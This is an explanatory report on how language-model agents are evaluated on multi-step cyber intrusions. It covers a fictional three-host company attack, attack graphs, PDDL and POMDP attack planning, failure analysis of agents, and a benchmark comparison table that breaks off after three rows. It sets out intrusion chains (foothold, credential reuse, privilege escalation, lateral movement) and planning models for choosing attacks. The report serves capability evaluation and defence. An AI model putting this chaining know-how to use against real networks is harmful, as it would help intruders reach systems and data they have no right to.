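# Measuring language model agents' ability to plan multi-step cyber intrusions

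## What is a multi-step intrusion, and what does planning one involve?

A multi-step intrusion is an attack on a computer network that takes several steps, with later steps depending on earlier ones, and usually involves several machines. Attackers work this way because the machine that holds something worth stealing can seldom be reached directly from the internet. Since 2023, researchers at universities, AI companies and government institutes have been testing whether language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can carry out such attacks by themselves.

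The tests run on practice systems and borrow much of their method from the penetration test, an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. A penetration test goes further than a scan that lists faults, because it checks whether a fault has real consequences and whether several steps chain into something worse (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026, *AGENTCYBERRANGE*). Chaining means using what one step yields (access, a password, a fact) to make a later step possible.

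### An intrusion at a small company

Harrow Tiles is a fictional company that sells floor tiles online. Its network has three hosts, which are physical or virtual computers. The web server runs the shop, the office computer belongs to the bookkeeper, and the database holds the customer records. A firewall, software that controls which connections are allowed, lets anyone on the internet connect to the web server but not to the other two hosts. The web server can connect to the office computer because the shop delivers each day's orders to a folder there. Only the office computer can connect to the database.

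An attacker wants the shop's customer records. Only the web server is visible from outside, so the attacker first checks which software the shop runs and how old it is. The software is out of date and has a publicly known weakness, which the attacker uses to get control of a minor account on the web server. This account is the foothold, the first machine or account in a network that an attacker controls.

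The minor account can do very little, so the attacker searches again, this time from inside the server, and finds a settings file with a password in it. Whoever set up the server used the same password for its administrator account, so the attacker logs in as administrator. Gaining more rights on a host than the attacker began with is called privilege escalation. An administrator can read files that the minor account could not, and one of them holds the login that the shop uses to deliver orders to the bookkeeper's office computer. The attacker uses that login to get into that computer. Moving from one controlled host to another inside the same network is called lateral movement. The bookkeeper's accounting program has a saved connection to the database, which the attacker uses to copy the customer records.

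These steps are unremarkable individually, but the intrusion is hard because each needs something from an earlier one. The attacker cannot move to the office computer without the delivery login, cannot read the delivery login without administrator rights, and cannot get those rights without the password in the settings file. The attacker also could not have planned the whole route at the start, because most of the facts it depended on were not visible from outside.

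The story as told is also too tidy. A real server would hold a dozen things that look useful and lead nowhere: a folder of old staff passwords that no longer work, say, or a second program that seems vulnerable and isn't. Human testers deal with this by searching broadly first and then following one promising path in depth. All the while they decide which paths to pursue and when to give one up, according to Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*

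Security practitioners have two standard vocabularies for describing intrusions. One is the "kill chain", a term borrowed from the military. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), three analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin, adapted it to intrusions in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. Their chain has seven phases, from reconnaissance through delivery and exploitation to "actions on objectives", such as copying data out of the network.

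ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attackers' observed behaviour, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It sorts that behaviour into tactics, which are attackers' goals, and techniques, which are the ways they achieve them (MITRE, *Get Started*). The October 2026 version for company networks has 15 tactics and 227 techniques (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Most of the Harrow story fits under the tactics of initial access, discovery, credential access, privilege escalation and lateral movement.

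Both vocabularies describe intrusions well, but neither is a method for planning one. An attacker at Harrow who had memorised all 227 techniques would still have to work out which to use next on this server, given what the settings file contained.

### Agents, puzzles and ranges

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it cannot run programs or retain information from one call to the next. An agent is a language model that acts in a loop, choosing actions, running tools and reading the results. The scaffold is the software around the model that provides the tools, memory and loop.

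At Harrow, the loop might start with the scaffold giving the model a goal and a list of available tools. The model writes a request to examine the web server. The scaffold runs the tool and adds the output to the text the model reads next, and the model writes another request. This continues until the agent reaches the goal, gives up or runs out of budget.

According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a passive model becomes an operator of this kind when it is given tools, feedback from the environment and lasting memory. The earliest systems lacked the first two, so a person had to type in every command the model suggested and copy the result back.

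Sources define "scaffold" and "harness" differently. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) reserves "scaffold" for the instructions, tool descriptions and handling of context that shape the model's behaviour, and uses "harness" for the code that runs the loop. The United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses "harness" for the whole surrounding layer. This report uses "scaffold" in that wide sense. The same model can behave very differently with different prompts, tools and memory, as Hugging Face also stresses. A test score therefore reflects the model and scaffold together, and improving the scaffold may raise the score without any change to the model.

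Evaluators test agents mainly with capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges. A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained security puzzle, solved by retrieving a hidden string called the flag. These tasks are easy to grade because a program only has to check whether the agent's answer matches the flag. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising or testing attack and defence.

Mahmoud Ghanem of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, explains the difference in a talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025). He describes the typical capture-the-flag task as a handful of small simulated machines on a flat network, where every machine can reach every other. It has few false leads, and an agent can learn the layout with a quick scan. A range has firewalls between its parts, and an agent has to explore, back out of dead ends, and try a weakness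 found in one part of the network in another. A document on one machine may reveal how a distant part of the network is built. Success can also require more than finding a string, such as getting data out, or doing so without setting off an alarm.

An evaluator could turn the Harrow Tiles network into either a set of puzzles or a range. For the puzzles, the evaluator would split it into three parts: a web server with a known weakness and a flag behind it, an office computer with the login supplied, and a database with the connection already open. Each would test a real skill, but an agent could solve all three without noticing that the password in the settings file was worth keeping, because nothing later depends on it. For the range, the evaluator would leave the network whole and give the agent only the shop's address.

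Evaluators build ranges because of the gap between those versions. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, even expert-level capture-the-flag tasks test specific skills in isolation, while real attacks chain dozens of steps across hosts and network segments and take human experts hours to weeks. The distinction between ranges and capture-the-flag tasks is mostly a convention, though. Ghanem concedes that an evaluator could add a monitor, decoy hosts or further steps to any capture-the-flag task. AISI has mostly chosen to build from scratch instead, so that its tests realistically represent the kinds of system it cares about. A "range" with three machines and one obvious route would test very little planning, so a test's label is not a reliable guide to what it demands.

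### Four abilities behind one score

Suppose that an agent attempts the whole Harrow intrusion and fails. The final score is zero. That zero could reflect a lack of any of four abilities:

- **Carrying out a step.** The agent knows that it should use the weakness in the shop software, but writes a faulty command or lacks the right tool.
- **Choosing which step comes next.** It has a foothold and a password, and spends the rest of the run examining the shop's product pages.
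- **Remembering what has been learned.** It finds the password, fills the next hour with other output, and no longer has the password to hand when a login screen appears.
- **Recovering from failure.** The old staff passwords do not work, and it goes on trying them.

"Planning" here means the last three together. This is broader than the usage in older computer science, where planning often meant working out a full sequence of actions from a complete description of the problem, as in the attack graphs and planning languages that came before language models. An intruder starts without a complete description of Harrow's network and learns it piece by piece, partly through actions that fail. Planning therefore requires keeping track of what has been found and being willing to change course, as well as choosing a good first move.

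A little arithmetic shows how much weight the last ability can carry. Imagine an agent that succeeds at any single step nine times in ten, and imagine that somebody always tells it the right step to take. Over six steps, its chance of finishing is 0.9 multiplied by itself six times, or about 53%. Over thirty steps it is about 4%. Now let the agent notice each failure and try that step once more, with the same odds. Its chance per step rises to 99%, and its chance of finishing thirty steps rises to about 74%. It is no better at any single attempt than before. (Real steps are less obliging than this, since whatever spoiled the first attempt will often spoil the second, so the figures are only an illustration.)

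Researchers who read the transcripts of failed runs have divided failures in similar ways. Deng and colleagues describe two types. In the first, the agent describes the correct attack but fails to carry it out, for example because of a malformed command or a missing tool. In the second, the agent has already used its tools successfully in the same session but still fails the task because it loses credentials it found earlier, commits to one path too soon, or keeps exploring without acting. Some agents complete the individual stages but fail to connect them.

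*MazeRunner* (2026) uses five finer categories. Two concern execution and information-gathering, namely code that does not work and searches that fail to find the needed facts. The other three are pursuing the wrong target despite sufficient clues, forgetting clues, and abandoning a route that was working. Agents can fail at recovery by giving up too early, as in that last category, or by repeating the same failing command; *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) describes both.

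*Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) describes a memory failure in which an agent lost track of which host it was on and searched for the flag on the attacking machine instead of the target. In another case, the flag appeared in the middle of a long output, but the model's summary recorded only that it had collected some information about the system. That could be classed as a failure to remember or a failure to read. Other categories overlap too. If an agent mistypes a command and corrects it on the next turn, an evaluator could count this as slightly clumsy execution or as recovery from a small failure. Either label works if the evaluator sets the rule before counting.

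These categories show what can go wrong but not how often it goes wrong now, since many of the transcripts come from older models or weaker scaffolds. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compares an older penetration-testing system with a newer one, but draws its failure analysis entirely from the older system. It warns that claims about planning as the bottleneck therefore rest mainly on the weaker scaffold.

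Evaluators seldom measure the four abilities separately. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most evaluations test isolated skills rather than a full attack, so planning has little effect on the results. In tests of longer attacks, all four abilities affect the result at once. He and colleagues found that most benchmarks record only whether the agent fully solved the task, so an agent that does everything except submit the flag gets the same zero as one that never made a serious attempt. To identify why runs failed, Deng and colleagues had two researchers label them independently and then settle their disagreements. This process is slow and still depends on judgement about what the agent was trying to do.

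### What defenders and regulators need to know

The chain seems to favor the defender. Because an intruder has to complete every phase, Hutchins and colleagues reasoned that one effective obstacle at any phase is enough to stop the attempt. If Harrow's administrator had used a fresh password, the intrusion described above would have ended at the web server.

But that holds only for an intruder with one route. An intruder that recovers well will look for another route. Hutchins and colleagues expected persistent human attackers to do the same, which is why they advised defences at several phases at once. How much a single fix helps therefore depends on which abilities the attacker has. It may help a great deal against an agent that executes well but recovers badly. Decoys, such as a false password planted on the web server, mislead the attacker about which step to take next, so they are most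 effective against an agent that chooses badly.

Chains are also easy to miss when a defender checks faults one at a time and ranks each by how bad it looks alone. AISI describes a misconfiguration that let an ordinary user of a shared system reach other users' work and data by combining five independent steps. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but they thought a routine review would have been unlikely to find it.

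Regulators face a related problem when they ask whether a model has become dangerous enough to need extra protections. A low score might mean that the agent lacked a tool or some documentation. Deng and colleagues think engineering can readily fill such gaps. People outside the model's developer could do that work, so a score that is low for this reason offers little reassurance. A low score caused by poor planning is somewhat more reassuring, though better scaffolds can improve planning too.

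Who uses the model also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that when people and AI systems attack together, the people provide the strategy, break the operation into manageable pieces and step in after errors, while the AI handles technical subtasks. The human share of that work is mostly planning. A model that can only execute makes a skilled intruder faster, but one that can also plan could enable someone without those skills to reach Harrow's database. A regulator who sees only a failed run cannot tell how far a model is from being able to do that.

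## How did attack graphs and planning languages represent an intrusion?

To judge how far a failed intrusion got, an evaluator needs to know which routes were open to the intruder. Security researchers began to map these routes by computer in the late 1990s, to help defenders see which small faults could combine into a serious break-in. Their first tool was the attack graph, a diagram of the states an attacker can reach and the actions that lead from one to another. Some researchers later rewrote the same information as a planning problem, so that general-purpose planning software could search it for routes.

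A simplified version of Harrow Tiles makes these methods easier to compare. It has the same three hosts, but the attacker no longer has to hunt for passwords. The office computer now has two accounts, the bookkeeper's and one for guests, and anyone who controls the web server can get into either. Only the bookkeeper's account has the saved connection to the database, so the guest account is a dead end. An attacker can hold five positions: outside the network, the web server, the guest account, the bookkeeper's account and the database.

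### Attack graphs

By 1998, administrators had scanners that checked a machine against a list of known weaknesses. In *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, Swiler and Phillips (1998) complained that such a list does not show how the weaknesses on it lead to a break-in. The system they designed at Sandia National Laboratories takes three inputs: attack templates, which describe generic steps and the conditions each step requires; a configuration file, which describes the network; and an attacker profile, which describes the assumed intruder's skills and equipment. The program matches the templates to the network and links the steps that fit together.

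Each node of the resulting graph represents a stage of the attack, defined by the machines the intruder has reached, the rights the intruder has on them, and the changes the intruder has made so far. Each edge is one action, weighted by its cost or its chance of success. The attack with the lowest total cost is the shortest path through the graph, which standard algorithms find quickly. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the same algorithms can find the attack most likely to succeed, because multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding their logarithms. Swiler and Phillips expected the weights to be rough, since they would come from expert opinion, attack statistics and experiments, so they recommended examining every path close to the best one.

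The program can build the graph backwards from the goal. At Harrow it would start with the database and look for steps that end there. It would find a step from the bookkeeper's account, then a step into that account from the web server, and then a step into the web server from outside. It would never reach the guest account, because no step leads from that account towards the database.

Sheyner, Haines and colleagues made the idea more exact in 2002, in a paper that appears in Longstaff and Wing's *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (2004). They used model checking, which had already worked well for finding bugs in hardware circuits. A model checker takes a formal description of a system and a property that should always hold, and searches for a sequence of events that breaks the property. Here the system was a network, and the property was a statement such as "the intruder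 never gains administrator rights on the database host". Their model checker returned every sequence that broke the property, whereas an ordinary one stops after finding one.

Formally, their attack graph is a tuple (S, τ, S₀, Sₛ), where S is a set of states, τ is the set of transitions between them, S₀ is the set of initial states, and Sₛ is the set of states in which the intruder has succeeded. The researchers proved that the graph their algorithm builds contains every attack the model allows and no states that aren't part of an attack.

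Their first test network had two target hosts behind a firewall, an intrusion detection system and four possible attack steps. Its description needed 91 yes-or-no variables, which allow 2⁹¹ combinations, although the intruder could reach only 101 of them. The tool needed about five seconds. The researchers then added two hosts, four attack steps and some further weaknesses and firewall settings. The new graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges and took two hours to build. (The model checking itself took five minutes of that. The slow part was the code that turned the results into a graph, which they were still improving.)

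A defender can use the complete graph to compare fixes. Sheyner and colleagues looked for critical sets, sets of attack steps whose removal leaves the intruder no route to the goal. Finding the smallest critical set is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for every graph, but a simple procedure finds a reasonable one in time proportional to the graph's size times the number of attack steps. At Harrow, a defender could stop the intruder by blocking only the step into the bookkeeper's account, while blocking the guest account would not help.

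They also assigned each attack step a probability of detection, though they admit the figures were arbitrary. With those figures, an intruder who made the best choices reached the goal undetected 20% of the time. Adding a monitor on the traffic between the two hosts cut this to 2.5%, while adding one on the target host cut it only to 16%. Few administrators would have guessed the size of that difference from a list of weaknesses.

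### Why monotonicity matters

Sheyner's tool produced very large graphs on larger networks. When Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) tested it in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, a network of ten hosts with five weaknesses each took about 15 minutes and produced a graph with 10 million edges. They also quote a review by Lippmann and Ingols that had found no system able to analyse more than 20 hosts.

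The simplified Harrow network shows where the edges come from. In a graph like Sheyner's, each node records everything the attacker holds at a given moment. An attacker who controls the web server and the bookkeeper's account is in one state, and also controlling the guest account is a different state. Harrow has seven such states, and three sequences of moves end at the database. One goes straight there, and the other two are the same attack with a detour to the guest account at different times.

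The number of states grows exponentially with the number of dead ends. If the office computer had k guest accounts, the attacker could hold any combination of them at each stage after the web server, which gives 1 + 3 × 2ᵏ states. That is 7 states for one guest account, 3,073 for ten, and more than three million for twenty, even though twenty guest accounts add only twenty positions to the network and none of them helps the attacker.

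In 2002, Ammann and colleagues proposed assuming monotonicity, which means that an attacker never loses anything already gained. No move can then spoil a later one, so the order of moves doesn't matter and the analysis no longer has to track combinations. It starts with what the attacker holds, adds everything now within reach, and repeats until a pass adds nothing new. At Harrow, the first pass adds the web server, the second adds both accounts on the office computer, and the third adds the database. Every pass except the last adds at least one position, so a network with 24 positions needs at most 24 passes.

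*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005), a network analyser from Princeton University, belongs to the same family. It uses a logic programming language to express the facts about a network and the rules of attack. Under one rule, an attacker can run programs on a host if the host runs a service with a remotely usable weakness and the attacker can reach that service over the network. The engine applies the rules to the facts until it can derive nothing more. Once it has the facts, MulVAL can analyse a network of thousands of machines in seconds. In a trial on a real network with hundreds of users, it found a violation of the security policy, which the administrators fixed.

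In the 2006 paper, Ou moved from finding single attack paths to drawing the complete graph. Each node in this "logical attack graph" is a single fact, such as "the attacker can run programs on the web server", and the edges show which other facts it depends on. Ou and colleagues describe their graph as showing why an attack can happen, whereas older graphs show how. The graph's size grows polynomially with the size of the network. They generated graphs for fully connected networks of 1,000 machines on an ordinary desktop computer of the time, with running times that grew between the square and the cube of the number of machines.

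The monotonic assumption sacrifices some realism. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) points out that a failed attempt can lock an account or crash a server, which closes a route that had been open. Ou and colleagues argue that almost every attack has its root cause in how somebody configured the network, so an analysis can usually ignore such details and still find the cause. That seems right for a defender deciding what to repair, because a monotonic analysis errs on the safer side by overestimating what the attacker can do. It is less suitable for following a live attempt. If an agent at Harrow locks the bookkeeper's account with wrong password guesses, the monotonic graph still shows the route as open, and an evaluator relying on it would misread everything the agent does afterwards.

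### An intrusion as a planning problem

Planning is an old branch of AI research, with its own software and competitions. A planning problem has four parts, which *From Sands to Mansions* (2024) writes as (P, A, I, G):

- **P, the predicates.** These are statements about the world that are either true or false, such as "the attacker controls the web server".
- **A, the actions.** Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which it makes true or false.
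- **I, the initial state.** This lists what is true at the start.
- **G, the goal.** This lists what must be true at the end.

A plan is a sequence of actions that turns the initial state into one where the goal holds. The standard notation, PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), divides a planning problem into two files. The domain file contains the predicates and actions, and the problem file contains the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. To model a second company, an evaluator could keep the domain file and write only a new problem file.

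Boddy, Gohde and colleagues (2005), in *Course of Action Generation for Cyber Security Using Classical Planning*, brought intrusions into classical planning. Their planner generated attacks on a simple but realistic web-based document management system. They focused mainly on insiders, and their model could include physical actions such as looking over a colleague's shoulder.

Harrow needs two predicates. "Controls x" means that the attacker controls position x, and "leads-to x y" means that something at x lets its controller into y. One generic action covers every step:

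```
(:action move
  :parameters   (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (controls ?x) (leads-to ?x ?y))
  :effect       (controls ?y))
```

In the initial state the attacker controls only the outside position. Four "leads-to" facts hold: outside leads to the web server, the web server leads to the guest account and to the bookkeeper's account, and the bookkeeper's account leads to the database. The goal is "controls database".

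A planner that searches forwards finds a single possible move at the start, into the web server. Two moves are then possible. If the planner tries the guest account, it gains a position from which no "leads-to" fact starts, so the database is no closer than before. If it tries the bookkeeper's account, the move to the database becomes possible. A planner that minimises the number of moves returns this plan:

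1. Move from outside to the web server.
2. Move from the web server to the bookkeeper's account.
3. Move from the bookkeeper's account to the database.

The example is small, but the preconditions alone determined the order of the plan. Nobody had to tell the planner that the web server comes first or that the guest account is a dead end.

### A planner inside a commercial product

A planned attack may still fail on a real machine. Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte (2013) tried to address this problem in *Attack Planning in the Real World*, work they first presented in 2010. All three were at Core Security, which sold a penetration-testing product called Core Impact. The product already had a library of exploits, programs that take advantage of particular weaknesses, but its users had to choose which exploit to run against which host, and in what order.

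The researchers wrote software that translates the product's contents into PDDL. Each exploit in the library becomes an action whose preconditions are the exploit's requirements, including the exact operating system version. The hosts, connections and services that the product has recorded become the problem file. An off-the-shelf planner then looks for the plan with the shortest total running time, and the product carries out the plan on the target network.

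The translation is verbose because an exploit needs a separate action for each operating system it works on. The product had about 700 exploits, of which almost 300 worked remotely and went into the model. The model had about 1,800 actions in total, and its domain file was as many as 28,000 lines long.

Planners coped with this easily. Lucangeli Obes and colleagues tested two of them, Metric-FF and SGPlan, mostly on simulated networks:

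| What they scaled up | Result |
|---|---|
| Machines in the network | A plan for 480 machines in 25 seconds, using less than 4 GB of memory |
| Depth of the attack | Twenty successive moves to a new host gave a plan of more than 60 steps, with no increase in memory use |
| Exploits available | Going from 120 to 240 raised the running time by 124% or 163%, depending on the planner |
| Hosts to capture | A plan to capture 100 machines out of 200 in under 6 seconds |

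The planners managed this because they search only the promising parts of the attack graph and never build the whole of it.

The figure of more than 60 steps may overstate the intrusion's length relative to the ranges that evaluators now use, because it depends on what the modeller counted as a step. In a smaller example from the same work, only five of the plan's 19 steps are exploits. The other 14 record that one host can now connect to another, or that a host is now under the attacker's control. Another modeller could have folded those facts into the exploits and reported a five-step plan for the same intrusion. Step counts from different models or benchmarks are comparable only if both use the same definition of a step.

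Jörg Hoffmann, who wrote the Metric-FF planner and advised Core Security on its use, reviewed the field in *Simulated Penetration Testing* (2015). He observed that every exploit in the Core Security model has the same basic form, in which the attacker controls one host and gains another. If there is only one target, finding the best plan is therefore the same as finding the shortest path on a map of the network, which computer scientists have known how to do since the 1950s. The company still used a planner because it saved development time, could handle several targets at once, and left room for more complicated actions later.

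Hoffmann also found that the model published by Lucangeli Obes and colleagues was monotonic, meaning that no action in it takes anything away from the attacker. Lucangeli Obes and colleagues had criticised an earlier project for assuming monotonicity, because a failed exploit may crash its target, and had said that their own approach did not need the assumption. PDDL allows an action to make a fact false, so their approach could represent such losses, although the published model does not.

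A planner with a full map thus finds a sixty-step route easily. This version of the problem mostly leaves out what makes intrusions hard for human testers and language model agents. *Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) classes the Core Security model as "white-box", meaning that the hosts and their connections are known in advance. Lucangeli Obes and colleagues named incomplete knowledge as the main question they left open.

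### When the attacker does not know the network

Core Security's product dealt with missing knowledge by scanning everything first, then giving the planner the configuration that looked most plausible. The scanning took time and caused a lot of network traffic, and some uncertainty remained because scan results are sometimes wrong. Human intruders, by contrast, scan a little, try something, and use the result to decide what to scan next.

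Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann (2013), in *POMDPs Make Better Hackers*, which they had presented at a conference the year before, built a model of that behaviour. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes how to act well when the true state is hidden. It consists of:

- a set of states S, a set of actions A and a set of possible observations Ω;
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′;
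- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to s′;
- r(s, a, s′), the reward for that transition, which is negative when the action costs more than it gains;
- b₀, the initial belief, which gives every state a probability.

The attacker cannot see the state, so it keeps a belief b and revises it after each action a and observation o:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

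The sum covers all the ways the world could have arrived in s′. The factor in front gives more weight to states that make the observation likely. The division makes the new probabilities add up to one. Since the attacker cannot fix its moves in advance, the solution to a POMDP is a policy, a rule for choosing the next action based on what the attacker has done and observed so far.

Suppose an attacker at Harrow controls the web server and has found two logins for the office computer, one the shop uses to deliver orders and one that belonged to a former employee. One opens the bookkeeper's account and the other opens the guest account, but the attacker doesn't know which. It gives the delivery login a 60% chance of opening the bookkeeper's account. Trying a login properly takes 30 minutes. A scan takes five minutes and correctly identifies the bookkeeper's login nine times in ten.

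A scan doesn't change the network, so the belief update is simple. If the scan points to the delivery login, that login scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and the other login scores 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. Dividing 0.54 by the total of 0.58 gives a new belief of 93% for the delivery login.

The five-minute scan saves the attacker four minutes on average. Without it, the attacker tries the delivery login first and has to try the other one 40% of the time, so the expected time is 30 + 0.4 × 30 = 42 minutes. With it, the attacker follows the scan's advice and is wrong 10% of the time, so the expected time is 5 + 30 + 0.1 × 30 = 38 minutes. If the attacker had been 80% sure of the delivery login from the start, going straight ahead would have taken 36 minutes on average, and the scan would have wasted time. Scanning now has a benefit to weigh against the time it takes, and a good policy scans only where the result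 might change what the attacker does next.

Sarraute and colleagues work through a similar case with exploits. An attacker has two exploits for one machine, and a protection mechanism blocks both if it is switched on. The attacker last examined the machine 30 days ago, when the protection was off, and now thinks it more than 70% likely to be on. Controlling the machine earns 100 points and each attempt loses 10. Before any attempt, the second exploit has about a 20% chance of working, so its expected value is 100 × 0.2 − 10 = 10 points and it is worth trying. If the first exploit fails, the protection is even more likely to be on. The second exploit's chance of working then drops to about 5%, its expected value becomes negative, and the best policy is to give up on this machine and look elsewhere.

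This is a precise form of recovery from failure. A classical plan cannot express it because the planner fixes the whole sequence of actions before the first one is taken.

The difficulty is again the number of states, which is the number of configurations each machine can have, raised to the power of the number of machines. Even Sarraute and colleagues' example with one machine, two vulnerable programs and one protection mechanism has 20 states. They therefore solved POMDPs only for single machines and combined the answers. Their algorithm breaks the network into clusters, picks good paths through each cluster, and works out which machine to attack first in each part of the network. With about 100 machines and 100 exploits, it always finished within 37 seconds.

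They could check the quality of these shortcuts only on networks small enough to solve in full, which had at most six machines. On those networks, the shortcuts lost about 2% on average and 14% at worst. The average loss grew with the number of machines, reaching about 4% at six, and the loss at a hundred is unknown. They also assumed that the attacker knows the network's layout and is uncertain only about what runs on each machine. An outsider at Harrow would know neither. They had not yet compared their attacks with those of the product that scans first and plans afterwards, so their evidence did not quite support the paper's title.

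Hoffmann considers a simpler compromise in the 2015 review. The model drops the hidden configurations and gives each exploit a probability of success, such as 30%. Companies such as Core Security already collect statistics of this kind. In this model, however, the attacker can repeat an exploit until it works, whereas on a real host, an exploit that fails because the software is the wrong version will generally keep failing. Hoffmann addresses this by letting the attacker use each exploit only once on each host.

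The review classifies models by how they treat the attacker's uncertainty and how freely actions can affect each other. A model can ignore uncertainty, attach probabilities to outcomes, or represent hidden states. Its actions can range from simple hops between hosts, through monotonic gains, to actions that can also destroy something. The models that companies used were at the simple end of both scales. POMDPs are closest to real intrusions, but Hoffmann says it is wide open where their initial beliefs should come from. Nobody had good data on what a typical intruder believes about a network before starting.

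Other researchers avoided writing out beliefs by using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The program needs somewhere to practise, and *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) supplied an open-source network attack simulator. Simulators and planners both had a problem with realism. *HARMer* (2020) reviewed work on attack planning and concluded that most strategies had been run in isolation and never on a real network.

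### What these models offer an evaluator

Some of this older work suits evaluators who build cyber ranges today better than it suited the defenders of 2002. If a range comes with a planning model, a planner can compute a solution before any agent starts, so the evaluator knows that the range is solvable and how few moves it takes. At Harrow the minimum is three, so an agent that took four moves, including a visit to the guest account, made one unnecessary move.

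The model also makes it possible to count branches. Two ranges with ten hosts each may look equally hard even if one has a single route and the other has four routes and thirty dead ends. A range's advertised number of hosts or steps doesn't show this difference.

Preconditions also help explain why a run failed. If an agent stops before reaching the database, the evaluator can check which preconditions of the next move were true at that point. An agent that never got into the bookkeeper's account was missing a precondition, while one that had the account but spent its remaining budget on the guest account had met the preconditions and either chose badly or forgot what access it had. The evaluator can't tell those last two explanations apart from the preconditions alone, but can rule out several others.

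Some of the old limitations also matter less here. Defenders struggled to supply complete data about their networks, which change every day, and Swiler and Phillips warned that keeping the configuration files by hand would be tedious and error-prone. The evaluator designed the range and already has its configuration. Scale is also less of a problem, at least for planning models that assume full knowledge, since planners handled hundreds of machines on 2010 hardware. It is still a problem when working out the best possible behaviour of an agent that starts out ignorant of the network, which is the fairer comparison for a language model. The full-knowledge plan is a poor benchmark for such an agent because it would skip the detour into the guest account, even though an agent that scans sensibly, follows a reasonable lead there and comes back has made no mistake.

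The action model is the hardest part to get right, because somebody has to write down every action with its preconditions and effects. A solution is "known" only relative to that list. Hoffmann points out that defenders cannot conclude a network is safe because the model contains no attack, since the real network may allow actions that nobody modelled. Evaluators face the same problem when an agent reaches the database by a route missing from the graph. *From Sands to Mansions* argues that many attack-planning models use actions too abstract or too few to reflect real intrusions. Richer models take more work, and *Automated Post-Exploitation Attack Chain Exploration* (2026), which plans attacks within a single host, still relies on a domain file that its researchers wrote from their own analysis of how attackers behave.

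Language models may take over some of this writing. *CVE2AP* (2026) uses them to turn published descriptions of weaknesses, which are ordinary prose, into attack paths in PDDL. It reports that most existing approaches still assume a person builds the model. (This is a separate use from agents that call on a classical planner while they attack, as in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025).)

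*CVE2AP* notes that each action in a generated model must follow the formal rules of planning and also make sense as security knowledge. Software can do most of the formal checking. A parser rejects malformed files, and a planner shows whether the actions connect the initial state to the goal. Neither can detect a well-formed action that is false. If a language model wrote by mistake that Harrow's guest account leads to the database, the planner would accept the file and return a three-move plan through that account. Catching the error requires a person who knows the network, or a test of the move on the machine itself.

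## Which benchmarks test chaining, and which test single skills?

An agent that is good at each step of an intrusion may still rarely complete the whole attack. AISI tests agents on a simulated corporate attack with 32 steps. An agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time, independently of the other steps, would complete all 32 with probability 0.95³², or about 19%. At 99% per step, it would complete about 72% of its runs. It would need a success rate of nearly 98% per step to complete half of them.

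One retry per step again helps a great deal. It raises the agent's chance of finishing from 19% to about 92% if the agent notices every failure, and to about 43% if it notices only half of them. Some failures are easy to miss. At Harrow Tiles, for example, a login that opens the useless guest account looks like a success.

Steps are seldom equally difficult, and their outcomes may not be independent. An agent that always completes 31 steps and has a 19% chance at the remaining one also finishes 19% of its runs, but one retry at that step increases that only to 34%. Failures can share a cause, such as a missing tool that several steps need. This clustering can raise the completion rate, because if all the agent's failures fell in the same 5% of runs, it would finish the other 95%. A real network may also offer a way around a failed step. Evaluators therefore can't work out how an agent will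 do on a whole intrusion from its average score on separate steps, and have to run the whole chain to find out.

### Features of a chaining test

Five features make a test one of chaining:

- The target has several hosts, so the agent has to move between them and keep track of where it is.
- Later steps need something the agent found earlier, as the office computer at Harrow needs the delivery login.
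- There are false trails, such as the old staff passwords, so the agent has to choose what to pursue and when to stop.
- Nobody gives the agent the route. An evaluator who hands over a list of subtasks has already done part of the planning.
- The evaluator verifies the final goal, for example by checking that the customer records really left the network, and does not rely on the agent's own account.

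The second feature matters most, because a network of twenty hosts amounts to twenty separate tests if an agent can attack them in any order and nothing it gains from one host carries over to the next.

Most academic benchmarks also lack the first feature. In 2025, Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues found in *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security* that nearly all of them used single machines or isolated services. They also matched six benchmarks to the tactics in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. In one, 69% of the content concerned getting in and only 15% concerned the main activities that follow, such as lateral movement. They compared this with an estimate that attackers spend about 80% of their time on lateral movement. That estimate comes from a security company's 2016 white paper, which is no longer online, so it is weak support for a precise target, but a test of intrusion that stops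 once the attacker gets in is still hard to defend.

The number of tactics a benchmark covers is a poor guide to whether it tests chaining, as Missotten and colleagues point out. 3CB covers almost every tactic, but has only about one target per scenario. An agent could get full marks on it without taking a password from one machine and using it on another.

The table applies the five features to nine tests. Some cells are judgements of degree.

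| Test | What it measures | Several hosts and dependent steps? | Route and false trails | What counts as success | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solving 40 competition puzzles | No, each puzzle stands alone | Agent finds the route unless the evaluator supplies subtasks; few false leads | Finding the flag | Yes |
| CyberGym | Reproducing 1,507 known flaws in open-source software | No, one program at a time | Agent receives a description of the flaw | Triggering the flaw | Yes |
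| ExploitBench | Turning 41 known browser flaws into control of a program | One program, with stages that build on each other | Agent receives the flaw's description and its fix | Running code of the agent's own, with credit for earlier stages | Yes |
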